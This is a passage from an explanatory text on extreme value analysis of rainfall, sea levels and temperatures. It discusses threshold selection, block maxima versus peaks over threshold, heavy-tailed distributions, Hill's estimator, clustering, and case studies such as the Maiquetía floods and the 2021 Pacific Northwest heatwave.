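At our rain gauge, where μ is 51.0 mm and σ is 15.6 mm, rainfall exceeds a threshold of 40 mm about 2.02 times a year, by an average of 15.6 mm. The 100-year level is then 40 + 15.6 × (log 2.02 + 4.60), or 123 mm, as before.

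### Choosing the threshold

The trade-off resembles the one for blocks. A high threshold leaves few exceedances, and a low one includes ordinary values that don't follow the GPD. Analysts traditionally decide by eye. For a GPD with ξ below 1, the mean exceedance of a threshold v is

(σ_u + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ)

which is a straight line in v. The analyst plots the observed mean exceedance against v and looks for the point above which the plot is roughly straight. She can also estimate ξ at many thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimates stay steady. Both plots are hard to read, since neighbouring points share most of their data and the highest thresholds have few exceedances.

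*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 proposed replacements for this judgement and tries most of them on summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016, with 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. The methods based on the GPD gave thresholds from 13.6 mm, which leaves 663 exceedances, to 53.1 mm, which leaves 34. The estimated shape varied from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimated 100-year level only from 108 to 125 mm.

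Another group of methods uses variants of Hill's estimator, which assumes that ξ is positive and averages the logarithms of the ratios between the largest values and the threshold. Their estimates of the 100-year level ranged from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is not credible, because 17 summer days in the 139-year record had more than 65 mm of rain.

Belzile and Davison also simulated data from known distributions and found which threshold gave the best estimate of the data's 99.9 percent point in each sample. It usually lay between the 87 and 90 percent points, but no selection method was best for every distribution. They point out that most tails change gradually, so there is no "correct threshold". An analyst should therefore report how the estimated return level changes over a range of thresholds. A confidence interval computed at a single threshold omits the uncertainty that comes from choosing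 it.

### Storms that last several days

The Poisson argument treats exceedances as independent, but a three-day storm can produce three of them. The usual remedy is *declustering*, which groups exceedances that occur close together and keeps only the highest in each group. The analyst must choose how many days below the threshold separate one storm from the next, and that choice can change the number of storms counted.

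Skipping this step biases the return level. Suppose the two exceedances a year at our gauge came from only 1.2 separate storms a year, whose peaks had the same exponential distribution. Using λ = 2 instead of 1.2 would raise the 100-year level by 15.6 × log(2/1.2), or 8 mm. The error is on the safe side here, but it makes the design more expensive.

### Blocks against thresholds

How much precision do thresholds add? The table gives large-sample standard errors for the 100-year level at our gauge, assuming that ξ is truly zero, that the models hold exactly and that all exceedances come from separate storms:

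| Data from 50 years | ξ fixed at zero | ξ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Annual maxima | 8.9 mm | 15.9 mm |
| Above 51 mm, one a year | 10.4 mm | 16.8 mm |
| Above 40 mm, two a year | 8.4 mm | 16.0 mm |
| Above 26 mm, five a year | 6.2 mm | 14.3 mm |

Thresholds do worse than annual maxima with one exceedance a year. With ξ fixed at zero, the two methods perform equally well at about 1.65 exceedances a year, the figure Cunnane reported in 1973. With five a year, thresholds are clearly better if ξ is known, but the advantage shrinks to 10 percent if ξ must be estimated. A threshold of 26 mm may also be too low for the GPD to hold.

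Earlier simulation studies are consistent with this. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2015) reports that Caires found thresholds more accurate when they supplied at least two values per block, and the two methods similarly accurate with more than 200 years of data. The paper's own theoretical comparison is more favourable to blocks. For estimates based on probability-weighted moments, which are equivalent to L-moments, blocks gave smaller errors over a wide range of conditions, especially when ξ was below about 0.2.

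*A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) shows that the better method depends on the parent distribution. If the parent is a GPD, as the exponential and uniform distributions are, exceedances follow the GPD exactly at any threshold, while block maxima follow the GEV only approximately. With n total observations, the error in the estimated shape shrinks roughly like 1/√n for thresholds but only like n^(−1/3) for blocks, so halving the error takes about four times as much data with thresholds and eight times as much with blocks. If the parent is a GEV, the error shrinks faster with blocks. For normal and gamma parents, neither method has a clear advantage in rate.

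When the rates are equal and both methods keep the same number of values, blocks have the lower variance and thresholds the lower bias. If each method uses its best number of values, thresholds combined with maximum likelihood have the smallest overall error, but an analyst who doesn't know the parent distribution can't calculate that number. Bücher and Zhou conclude that there is no winner between the two methods.

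For dependent data, they recommend choosing the method according to the quantity being estimated. Thresholds suit quantiles of the daily values, such as the level that a randomly chosen day exceeds with probability 0.001. Banks use a similar quantity, value-at-risk, which is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given small probability. Blocks suit return levels of the annual maximum, because the fitted location and scale already include the effect of clustering, which a threshold analysis has to estimate separately.

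Blocks also have practical advantages. Old flood records often contain only annual maxima, which rules out thresholds on the daily flows. Inspectors of heat exchangers also record only the deepest corrosion pit in each tube. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) applies a threshold to these maxima, which helps when the number of pits in each tube is unknown and possibly small. Annual blocks also cover every season, whereas a threshold analysis of the whole year has to allow for exceedances being more common in some months.

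If daily data exist, the analyst can recover some of the discarded information while still using blocks. One option is *sliding blocks*, which take the maximum of every run of 365 consecutive days instead of each separate year. These overlapping maxima are strongly dependent, but Bücher and Zhou report that in the heavy-tailed case, using them reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged.

She could also keep the two largest values from each block. Bücher and Haufs (2025), in *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics*, show that when the data are dependent, the usual way of fitting these pairs can give estimates that don't converge to the true parameters, even with unlimited data. For example, if each day's value is the larger of two independent shocks, that day's and the previous day's, a large shock appears on two successive days. The two largest values in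 a block are then usually the same, so the second adds no information, but the usual fit counts it as new evidence. Bücher and Haufs derive a correction for heavy-tailed data. The corrected estimate of the shape has a lower large-sample variance than one based on maxima alone, however strong the dependence.

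## What goes wrong when the tail is heavy?

When the number of trials grows from 1,000 to a million, the median maximum about doubles for exponential trials with mean 1, from 7.3 to 14.2, but grows tenfold for Pareto trials with α = 3.

The difference comes from how far trials overshoot a level when they exceed it. Exponential trials that exceed a level do so by 1 on average, whether the level is 10 or 100. For the Pareto trials, the average overshoot is half the level, or 5 for a level of 10 and 50 for a level of 100. When the tail is heavy, a new record therefore tends to beat the old one by a sizeable fraction of its value.

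### Which moments become infinite

The r-th moment of a distribution is the average of X^r. If the tail falls like x^(−1/ξ), the probability of a value between x and 2x is also proportional to x^(−1/ξ), and values in that range contribute an amount roughly proportional to x^(r − 1/ξ) to the average. Each doubling of x therefore multiplies the contribution by 2^(r − 1/ξ). If r is below 1/ξ, the contributions shrink and their sum is finite. Otherwise the sum is infinite, and so is the moment. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) gives the condition for a finite r-th moment of the GPD as rξ < 1.

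| Value of ξ | What becomes infinite | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Fourth moment | The usual standard error of a standard deviation |
| 1/3 | Third moment | The skewness, which then has no true value to estimate |
| 1/2 | Variance | The method of moments |
| 1 | Mean | L-moments, and the expected largest value in N years |

An analyst can't tell from a record that she has crossed one of these thresholds, because any 50 numbers have a finite mean and standard deviation. Quantiles, however, always exist. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) uses the median of the 50-year maximum as a measure of risk, and this median is finite for every ξ.

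### How large the Gumbel error is

At our rain gauge, the annual maxima have a mean of 60 mm and a standard deviation of 20 mm. The Gumbel fit gave a 100-year level of 123 mm and a 1,000-year level of 159 mm. Suppose the maxima really follow a GEV with ξ = 0.114, the average shape Britto and Bean cite from a worldwide survey of daily rainfall.

To find the true levels, we need the GEV with this shape and the same mean and standard deviation. Let Γ be the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and write g₁ = Γ(1 − ξ) and g₂ = Γ(1 − 2ξ). Then

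mean = μ + σ(g₁ − 1)/ξ

standard deviation = (σ/ξ)√(g₂ − g₁²)

With ξ = 0.114, g₁ is 1.0802 and g₂ is 1.1972. The standard deviation is therefore 1.530σ, which makes σ = 13.08 mm. The mean is μ + 0.703σ, which makes μ = 50.8 mm. The return level is μ + σ(e^(ξy) − 1)/ξ, where y is the reduced variate, 4.60 for 100 years and 6.91 for 1,000 years:

100-year level = 50.8 + 13.08 × 6.05 = 130 mm

1,000-year level = 50.8 + 13.08 × 10.51 = 188 mm

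The Gumbel estimates are too low by 7 mm and 29 mm. The true distribution gives the actual yearly chance that rain exceeds the Gumbel "1,000-year" level of 158.7 mm. At that level, the square bracket of the GEV formula is 1 + 0.114 × (158.7 − 50.8)/13.08 = 1.940. Raising this to the power −1/0.114 gives 0.00298, so the yearly chance of exceedance is 1 − e^(−0.00298), or about 1 in 340. A structure built for that level has a 13.8 percent chance of meeting a worse storm over 50 years, while its designer believed the chance was 4.9 percent.

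| Return period | Gumbel level | True level | True return period of the Gumbel level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86 mm | 84 mm | 11 years |
| 50 years | 112 mm | 115 mm | 43 years |
| 100 years | 123 mm | 130 mm | 72 years |
| 1,000 years | 159 mm | 188 mm | 340 years |
| 10,000 years | 195 mm | 264 mm | 1,250 years |

The two curves cross a little above the 20-year level. Below the crossing, the Gumbel law gives slightly high estimates, and its error stays within about 3 mm up to the 50-year level. Nearly all of a 50-year record lies below that level.

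A fitting method that resists outliers makes the error worse. If the hydrologist fits the Gumbel law by L-moments, the estimated 1,000-year level is 153 mm, which rain exceeds about once in 270 years. The method of moments uses the standard deviation, which responds more strongly than L-moments to the few very high values that a heavy tail produces, so it partly compensates for the wrong shape. This accidental compensation shrinks relative to the error as the return period grows.

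### Why short records hide a heavy tail

Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, argues that the Gumbel law has appeared to fit for decades largely because records were too short to reveal a heavier tail. He generated artificial records from GEV distributions with known positive shapes, then estimated the shapes from those records. When the true ξ was 0.15, the method-of-moments estimates averaged about zero for 20-year records and about 0.03 for 50-year records, too small to give many engineers a reason to abandon the Gumbel law.

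This bias arises because the method of moments estimates ξ from the skewness. Much of a heavy tail's skewness comes from very rare values, and most short records contain none of them. L-moment estimates are less biased. Koutsoyiannis's formula gives a bias of −0.04 for a 20-year record and −0.02 for a 50-year one.

Even with little bias, a test may lack the power to detect the heavy tail. He applied the standard L-moment test of the Gumbel law, at the 5 percent level, to 10,000 artificial records for each combination of shape and length. When the true ξ was 0.15, the test failed to reject the Gumbel law in 80 percent of the 20-year records and 62 percent of the 50-year records. The standard error given earlier for L-moments explains these figures. With 50 maxima, a one-sided test rejects the Gumbel law only if the estimated ξ is above 0.17, and with 20 maxima only if it is above 0.28, and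 both thresholds are higher than the true value. By the same approximation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a shape of 0.15 requires at least 150 years of data.

Koutsoyiannis also tested maximum likelihood in one experiment, with 30 years of data and the same shape parameter. The bias was about half that of L-moments, but the estimates varied just as much from sample to sample. In his real-world example, daily rainfall in Athens, the 136 annual maxima from 1860 to 1995 follow a Fréchet-type GEV, yet the Gumbel law seemed adequate for short stretches of the series.

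Threshold methods also have this problem. When Belzile and Davison simulated samples of 20 to 50 values from a GPD, maximum likelihood tended to underestimate ξ. They warn that extrapolating far into the tail from such a fit tends to underestimate extreme events.

Koutsoyiannis chose the shape parameter of 0.15 for his simulations, so they can't establish that rainfall has that value. Support for it has to come from long rainfall records.

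Koutsoyiannis's framing of the choice is also open to dispute. He dismisses negative shapes as of no practical interest in hydrology because nobody has demonstrated an upper limit to rainfall. This leaves the Gumbel law as the lightest tail an engineer can choose, so every departure from it raises the risk. But annual maxima can have a negative shape at finite n even without a physical limit, as normal maxima do. Koutsoyiannis replies that storm amounts are strongly skewed, unlike normal variables. His reply is convincing for storms but less so for quantities such as temperature.

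### How changing conditions can produce a power law

Most parent distributions that hydrologists use, including the exponential, gamma and lognormal, are in the Gumbel domain of attraction. Engineers have often taken this as a theoretical reason to prefer the Gumbel law. Koutsoyiannis's second argument is that this reason fails if the parent distribution's parameters vary.

The simplest case has exponential storms. In a given period, let a storm exceed y with probability e^(−ay), so that the mean storm is 1/a. Now let a vary at random between periods, following a gamma distribution with shape τ and mean τ/β. Averaging e^(−ay) over all possible values of a gives

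P(Y > y) = (1 + y/β)^(−τ)

This is a Pareto tail with ξ = 1/τ, although the tail within each period is exponential. With τ = 5 and β = 1, the average a is 5. If a stayed fixed at 5, a storm would exceed y = 2 with probability e^(−10), or 0.000045. When a varies, the probability is 3^(−5), or 0.0041, about 90 times as high. Nearly all of these large storms come from the rare periods in which a is small and the average storm is therefore large.

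Koutsoyiannis proved the same result for gamma-distributed storms. He also simulated 4,000 annual maxima, each the largest of five storms. When the parameter was fixed, the maxima lay almost on a straight line on Gumbel paper. When it varied as above, a GEV with ξ = 0.20 fitted them almost perfectly, and the Gumbel law was badly wrong at long return periods.

In another simulation he let a take only two values, 2 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75, which might represent a wet and a dry regime. The fitted ξ was again 0.20, but this parent is still in the Gumbel domain. Above a high enough level, nearly every exceedance comes from the wet regime, whose tail falls almost exponentially. The power law in the gamma case requires that a can come arbitrarily close to zero, so that the average storm of a period has no upper limit. If there is such a limit, the heavy tail is a finite-n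 effect. A designer who needs the 100-year level should still use the positive shape, but it will overestimate if she extrapolates far enough.

*Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall* (Hernández, Guenni and Sansó, 2006) finds the same contrast in a different model. The model represents daily rain as a hidden variable raised to some power, with negative values standing for dry days. Whatever the power, the maxima approach the Gumbel law if the hidden variable is normal and the Fréchet law if it follows Student's t-distribution. In the Fréchet case, ξ equals the power divided by the degrees of freedom. A t-distributed variable is a normal variable whose variance changes at random from draw to draw, so random variation in scale again produces the power law. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) likewise partly attributes the Gumbel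 law's underestimates of extreme rainfall to the assumption that the distribution of daily amounts does not change.

### The cost of estimating the shape

With 50 years of data, fitting all three GEV parameters can give a less accurate estimate than fitting a Gumbel distribution, even when the Gumbel law is wrong.

At the gauge whose true ξ is 0.114, the true 1,000-year level is 188 mm. By the large-sample formulas, the Gumbel estimate from the method of moments is 29 mm too low on average and has a standard error of 26 mm, for a root-mean-square error of 39 mm. A GEV fitted by maximum likelihood has almost no bias in large samples, but its standard error is 57 mm. The Gumbel estimate has the lower root-mean-square error until the record is about 150 years long.

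A dam owner may still prefer the GEV, because the Gumbel estimate is too low in most samples, whereas the GEV estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. If underestimating the storm could kill people and overestimating it would only mean using more concrete than necessary, root-mean-square error is the wrong criterion, because it weights errors in both directions equally.

A single value can also make a tail look heavy when it isn't. In the earlier example, a clerk entered the wettest day as 167 mm instead of 117. If the L-moments of the correct record match the Gumbel law, that mistake raises the estimated ξ from 0 to 0.11 and the 1,000-year level from 159 to 207 mm. A real but freakish storm of 167 mm would have the same effect. However, an analyst who dismisses such a value as a freak may discard the only evidence of a heavy tail in her record.

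Rainfall at Maiquetía, on the coast of Venezuela, illustrates both dangers. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) reports that simple extreme-value methods gave no particular cause for concern there before 1999. In December of that year, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day, almost three times the previous record. The resulting landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison report that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 gave such an event a return period of roughly 18 million years.

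Hernández and colleagues fitted a GEV to the 49 annual maxima from 1951 to 1999, including the disaster. They estimated the shape parameter ξ at 0.30, μ at 49 mm and σ at 21 mm, and put the return period of the 1999 storm at about 500 years. If we keep their μ and σ but set ξ to zero, a day with 400 mm of rain has a return period of 16 million years.

It is hard to say how far to trust the estimate of 0.30, because it depends heavily on one day. Hernández and colleagues give it a posterior standard deviation of 0.01, which is not believable for 49 maxima and a flat prior, since the usual formulas imply a standard deviation above 0.1. They estimate 500 years, but the true figure could easily be 150 or several thousand. The figure of 18 million years was clearly wrong.

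A positive estimate of ξ may also be only a finite-sample effect, as with the tail exp(−√x), whose limiting ξ is zero. In that case, the fitted value won't hold far beyond the data.

### Borrowing information about the shape

For the 1,000-year level at our gauge, about 90 percent of the GEV estimate's variance comes from not knowing the shape parameter ξ, so outside information about ξ is very valuable. The table compares typical errors with 50 years of data when the true ξ is 0.114. For the two priors, the error listed is the approximate posterior standard deviation.

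| Treatment of ξ | Typical error of the 1,000-year level |
|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 39 mm, mostly too low |
| Estimated from the record alone | 57 mm |
| Prior with standard deviation 0.12 | 44 mm |
| Prior with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.045 | 27 mm |
| Known exactly | 17 mm |

Martins and Stedinger proposed the wider prior for hydrology. The narrower prior uses the spread of true shapes between rain gauges worldwide, which Britto and Bean report. It halves the error if the gauge is typical, but the one at Maiquetía may not be. Britto and Bean treat values of ξ above 0.23 as implausible for snow loads. Applying the same limit to Venezuelan rain would have lowered the estimate of 0.30 and made the 1999 storm look rarer.

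A penalty on the likelihood has a similar effect. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) applies one to GEV parameters that depend on other variables, and describes it as weak prior information that stabilises the shape parameter ξ in small samples. Because the information is weak, the penalty mainly prevents absurd estimates and does little to distinguish ξ = 0 from ξ = 0.15.

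*Pooling* takes the information directly from other sites. If 20 gauges with 50 years each had the same ξ and independent maxima, a joint estimate of ξ would have a standard error of 0.024, compared with 0.107 for a single gauge. In the second part of his study, Koutsoyiannis pooled 169 long rainfall records in this way and estimated a common shape of 0.15. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) instead lets the parameters for sea levels vary along the US coast. It fits a GEV at each site, then combines the fits in a spatial model.

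Neighbouring gauges often record the same storm, so 20 gauges provide less information than 20 independent ones. The shape parameter ξ may also differ between gauges. Britto and Bean cite a study of precipitation in which ξ falls by about 0.07 for every 1,000 metres of altitude. A single ξ for a valley and the mountains above it would then be too low for the valley and too high for the mountains.

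Nearby stations can still record storms that are missing from a site's own data. Belzile and Davison mention that El Infiernito, a station in the mountains near Maiquetía, reportedly recorded 529 mm in a day during the floods of February 1951. Someone who had looked beyond the Maiquetía gauge would have known, almost 50 years before the disaster, that the region could produce such rain.

An engineer can also leave the estimate of ξ alone and add a safety margin in case the model is wrong. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, calculate the heaviest tail among all distributions within a set distance of the fitted one. The result depends on the measure of distance. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the most common choice, the worst tail can be so heavy that its mean is infinite, which makes the bound useless. For a family of stricter measures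 with a parameter α above 1, the worst case has the shape ξ/(1 − 1/α), so α = 2 doubles the fitted ξ. This margin is useful to an engineer who has already accepted a heavy tail, but it can't correct the far tail for one who has wrongly assumed the Gumbel law, because ξ is then zero and the formula leaves it at zero.

### Hill's estimator

If the analyst is confident that the tail is a power law, she can estimate ξ from the largest observations without fitting a GEV or a GPD. Take the k largest values and let u be the next largest. For a Pareto tail, the logarithm of the ratio between a value above u and u itself is exponential with mean ξ. *Hill's estimator*, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, is therefore the average of these logarithms:

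ξ̂ = (1/k) × Σ log(x_i/u)

To estimate the level that one trial exceeds with a small probability p, she multiplies u by (k/(np))^ξ̂, where n is the total number of trials.

The Hill estimator is attractive because it is precise. Its standard error in large samples is ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for maximum likelihood with a GPD, as Belzile and Davison explain in their review of threshold methods. With ξ = 0.114 and k = 100 exceedances, the standard errors are 0.011 and 0.111. The Hill estimator's error is about ten times smaller because it assumes that the tail is an exact power law measured from zero, and the estimate can be badly wrong if that assumption fails.

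Hill's estimator averages logarithms of numbers above 1, so it is always positive and can never indicate a light tail. For the 50 largest of 1,000 exponential trials, whose true ξ is zero, the threshold is about 3, the estimator returns about 0.26, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.04. The analyst would conclude with great confidence that the tail is heavy. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) shows the same failure for lognormal data. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) therefore warns against using a *Hill plot*, a graph of the estimate against k, to establish that a tail is heavy.

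The estimate also depends on where the scale of measurement starts. If we add 10 to every exponential trial in that example, as a change in a river gauge's reference level might do, the estimate drops from 0.26 to 0.07, although the shape of the tail doesn't change. A GPD fit would return the same ξ both times.

Even when the tail is truly heavy, the estimator can be wrong at realistic thresholds. At our gauge with ξ = 0.114, unlimited data above 100 mm would give an estimate of 0.18. The estimate would approach 0.114 only at thresholds far above any rain on record. Summer rainfall at Padova shows a similar pattern. Hill's estimator gave ξ = 0.29 at a threshold of 47.6 mm, which was selected by an automatic rule. Belzile and Davison found that the 100-year level based on Hill's estimator kept rising as they lowered the threshold to include more data, while the GPD estimate stayed roughly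 constant.

The choice of k adds uncertainty. The usual advice is to look for a flat stretch in the Hill plot, but the plot is often very rough and can have several flat stretches or none. Hill's estimator is better suited to daily market returns than to 50 years of rainfall data, because analysts of returns have thousands of observations and independent reasons to expect a power law.

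## What if trials are dependent or conditions change?

The formula F(x)^n requires trials that are independent and share one distribution. River flows meet neither condition, because each day's flow depends on the flow of the days before and the distribution changes with the seasons. Short-range dependence is fairly harmless for block maxima. Changing conditions cause more trouble, and hydrologists disagree about how to handle them.

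### Clusters of extremes

Suppose again that each day's value is the larger of two independent shocks, that day's and the previous day's. If a shock has the distribution H, a day stays at or below u only when both of its shocks do, so F(u) = H(u)². The maximum of n days depends on n + 1 shocks:

P(M_n ≤ u) = H(u)^(n+1) = F(u)^((n+1)/2)

A year of 365 such days therefore behaves like 183 independent ones. If each day has a 1/365 chance of exceeding some level, the expected number of exceedances is one a year, whether or not the days are dependent. But with the dependence, each large shock lifts two successive days above the level, so fewer years contain any exceedance. The chance of a year without one is 0.61, compared with 0.37 for independent days.

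The *extremal index* θ is the number between 0 and 1 for which, at high levels and for large n,

P(M_n ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

In the example θ is 1/2. Its reciprocal is the average number of exceedances in a cluster, here two.

The limit theorem still holds under this kind of dependence if the series meets a condition due to Leadbetter. When two stretches of the series are separated by a gap that is long but still a small fraction of n, whether one stayed below a high level must be almost independent of whether the other did. The condition permits heavy clustering within a storm but rules out strong links between distant extremes. Belzile and Davison explain that the maxima of a stationary series then still approach a GEV distribution.

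Under the Gumbel law, clustering only moves the location. If independent days would give annual maxima with location μ and scale σ, the dependent ones have the distribution

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ))^θ = exp(−e^(−(x − μ − σ log θ)/σ))

Since log θ is negative, the location falls, by 10.8 mm when σ = 15.6 mm and θ = 1/2. The scale and shape stay the same. For other shapes, the max-stability rule for m values applies with θ in place of m, so the scale also changes but ξ does not.

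A hydrologist who fits a GEV to annual maxima therefore doesn't need to know θ, but the approximation is somewhat less accurate because each maximum comes from fewer effective trials. With the tail exp(−√x), the penultimate shape for a year of daily values rises from 0.17 to 0.19 if θ is 1/2, and to 0.28 if θ is 0.1.

θ can equal 1 even when correlation is strong. It does in a normal series where each day's correlation with the day before is 0.9, so exceedances no longer cluster at high enough levels. But those levels are very high. If one day exceeds the level that is exceeded on average once in 365 days, the next day has a 0.48 probability of exceeding it too. For the once-in-36,500-days level, the probability is still 0.33.

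### Dependence that never fades

Leadbetter's condition fails if distant trials share something. Let every trial be √0.1 × Z + √0.9 × Z_i, where Z is one normal draw common to all trials and the Z_i are separate normal draws. Any two trials then have a correlation of only 0.1, however far apart they are. The maximum is

√0.1 × Z + √0.9 × (largest of the Z_i)

As n grows, the spread of the second term shrinks to zero, as it does for all normal maxima, but the first term's standard deviation stays at 0.32. The centred maximum therefore approaches a normal distribution, which is not one of the three limit laws.

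If Z stays the same for the whole record, 50 annual maxima contain only one draw of Z, so they can't be used to estimate how different the next 50 years could be. In real series with long-range dependence, the correlation fades, but so slowly that wet or dry spells can last for decades. A record may then cover only some of the conditions the river can produce, and confidence intervals that treat the years as independent are too narrow.

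### Exact distributions of maxima

Some hydrologists avoid limit laws by estimating the parent distribution and calculating the distribution of the maximum directly. In the *metastatistical* version, the analyst fits a separate distribution F_j to the ordinary storms of each year j and averages F_j(x)^(n_j) over the years, where n_j is the number of storms in year j. This uses far more data than 50 annual maxima.

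Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025), in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes*, argue that non-asymptotic distributions of maxima are of little practical use. Their main objection is that the analyst must first estimate the parent distribution, and the fitted parent already gives every quantile. The analyst can therefore read off the level that a storm exceeds once in T years on average without constructing a distribution of maxima.

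They illustrate this with sea-level records from Hornbæk in Denmark and Newlyn in Britain. After subtracting each year's mean level, they kept daily maxima at least 30 days apart, leaving 120 years of data at Hornbæk and 100 at Newlyn. At both sites, the metastatistical curve for annual maxima matched the upper tail of the averaged parent distribution, so the extra step added nothing.

In their simulations, the metastatistical method typically overestimated the 100-year level by about 25 percent when applied to 50 years of independent storms from a Weibull distribution of shape 0.8. Its estimates varied less than those of the GEV and the GPD, which had almost no bias. When the daily values were autocorrelated, declustering made the estimates worse. At a correlation of 0.9, it left only 12 to 24 storms a year, and the bias grew as the record became longer.

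A longer record normally helps, but here the estimate averages distributions that were each fitted to only a dozen storms. Their parameters are very uncertain, and averaging distributions with scattered parameters thickens the tail, much as random variation of scale does. With three years of data, the scatter differs between simulated records and partly cancels out, but with 50 years every average includes the full scatter, so the estimates are consistently too high. A variant that models the autocorrelation and keeps all the data had a smaller bias.

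Marani and Ignaccolo reported simulations that favoured the metastatistical method over the GEV. Serinaldi and colleagues reran them and traced the result to an inconsistent comparison. The published curves appeared to average the fitted quantiles for one method and the fitted probabilities for the other, and these averages give different answers. When they summarised both methods the same way, the metastatistical method's advantage disappeared.

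The case against the method is strong but has two gaps. First, all these simulations kept the true Weibull parameters the same every year, so averaging over years could only do harm. They don't test the method where parameters vary from year to year, which is what its inventors designed it for. Second, the redundancy argument defines the return level by the average number of exceedances. In the example with paired shocks, the level exceeded on one day in 36,500 is a 100-year level by that definition, but exceedances come in pairs, so only about one year in 200 contains any. An engineer who wants the chance that a dam overflows this year needs the distribution of the annual maximum, or at least θ.

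### Two kinds of storm in one record

Along many coasts, both hurricanes and ordinary storms can produce the wettest day of the year. The annual maximum stays at or below x only if the largest of each kind does. If the two kinds are independent, the probabilities multiply:

G(x) = G_ordinary(x) × G_hurricane(x)

Suppose ordinary storms give Gumbel annual maxima with μ = 50 mm and σ = 12 mm. A hurricane arrives once in ten years on average and brings 50 mm plus an exponential amount with a mean of 40 mm. The return levels are:

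| Return period | Ordinary storms alone | Hurricanes included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54 mm | 56 mm |
| 10 years | 77 mm | 83 mm |
| 100 years | 105 mm | 144 mm |
| 1,000 years | 133 mm | 234 mm |

Hurricanes barely affect the 2-year level, but they cause most of the exceedances above 90 mm. A 50-year record has a 16 percent chance of containing no hurricane day above that level, and the wrong curve would fit such a record well. When the record includes large hurricanes, a GEV fitted to all the maxima will usually have a positive ξ, even though both kinds of storm have exponential tails.

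The remedy is to classify the maxima by cause, fit a distribution to each group, and multiply the cumulative distribution functions. This describes the shape of the far tail better, but the hurricane curve then depends on about five storms in 50 years, so analysts usually need data from a wider region to estimate it.

Sometimes conditions differ for a whole year, as during El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The distribution of the annual maximum is then a weighted average of the distributions for each type of year instead of a product. Such a mixture can look heavy-tailed, as it did in Koutsoyiannis's simulation of wet and dry regimes.

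Katz and colleagues checked whether the seasons could explain the heavy tail at Fort Collins, Colorado, by letting the location and the logarithm of the scale follow a sine wave over the year. The fitted 100-year level for a single month ranged from about 1.1 inches in January to 4.3 inches in July. The estimated ξ was 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 from annual maxima, so the seasonal cycle did not explain the heavy tail.

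### Letting the parameters move

The same technique can represent a long-term trend. The simplest model lets the location of the GEV change steadily with the year t:

μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

Analysts usually hold the scale and shape constant, because a short record is barely enough to estimate a single value of ξ, let alone a trend in it. They maximize the likelihood as before, but let the location parameter vary by year, and test the slope μ₁ with a likelihood-ratio test. Katz and colleagues fitted this model to 86 annual maximum sea levels recorded at Fremantle, Western Australia, between 1897 and 1989, and found that the location parameter rose by 2.3 mm a year (p < 0.001).

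A significant slope doesn't show what caused the trend. Katz and colleagues also fitted a trend to US flood damage from 1932 to 1997, which grew by about 2.8 percent a year after inflation. They cite work by Pielke and Downton showing that damage per unit of wealth had not grown, so more valuable property may explain the increase without any change in floods. An engineer who attributed the whole trend to the climate could wrongly predict worse floods.

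The analyst can tie the trend to a physical cause by replacing the year with another variable, such as global mean temperature. The fitted model then gives the distribution for any level of warming, including none. Researchers compare the distributions with and without warming to study how climate change has altered the odds of extreme weather.

### The heatwave above the upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records across the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada by several degrees. The village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) studied the annual maximum temperature averaged over a region that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. The 2021 temperatures were about 5 °C above the usual annual maximum.

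Annual temperature maxima typically have a negative ξ, so the fitted GEV has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining the unexplainable* that two analyses of data from before 2021 produced limits below the temperatures recorded in that year's heatwave. Philip and colleagues did one analysis, and Bercos-Hickey and colleagues did the other, fitting stations one at a time. Both models allowed for global warming but still gave the heatwave a probability of zero.

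The upper limit is sensitive to ξ. If σ is 1.5 °C, the limit is 5 °C above μ when ξ is −0.3, 7.5 °C above when ξ is −0.2, and 15 °C above when ξ is −0.1. Seventy annual maxima aren't enough to reliably distinguish −0.3 from −0.2, so a fitted upper limit is a rough estimate with a wide margin of error and not a physical maximum.

Philip and colleagues could obtain a return period only by including the 2021 value in the fit. They estimated that such a heatwave has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year in the current climate and would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. They describe the 1 in 1,000 as a first-order estimate that assumes the event came from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. Including the event that prompted the study also tends to make it look more common than it is.

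There is some evidence against a common distribution. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that adding 2021 lowered the p-values of goodness-of-fit tests from generally above 0.2 to below 0.05 at many stations. Meteorologists also identified an unusual contributing cause, a plume of moist air that released heat as its vapour condensed over the Pacific, days before sinking over the region. The record may mix two populations, with 2021 the first example of the rarer one. A study that Zhang and colleagues cite searched climate simulations for comparable departures from normal temperatures and estimated their return periods at about 100,000 years.

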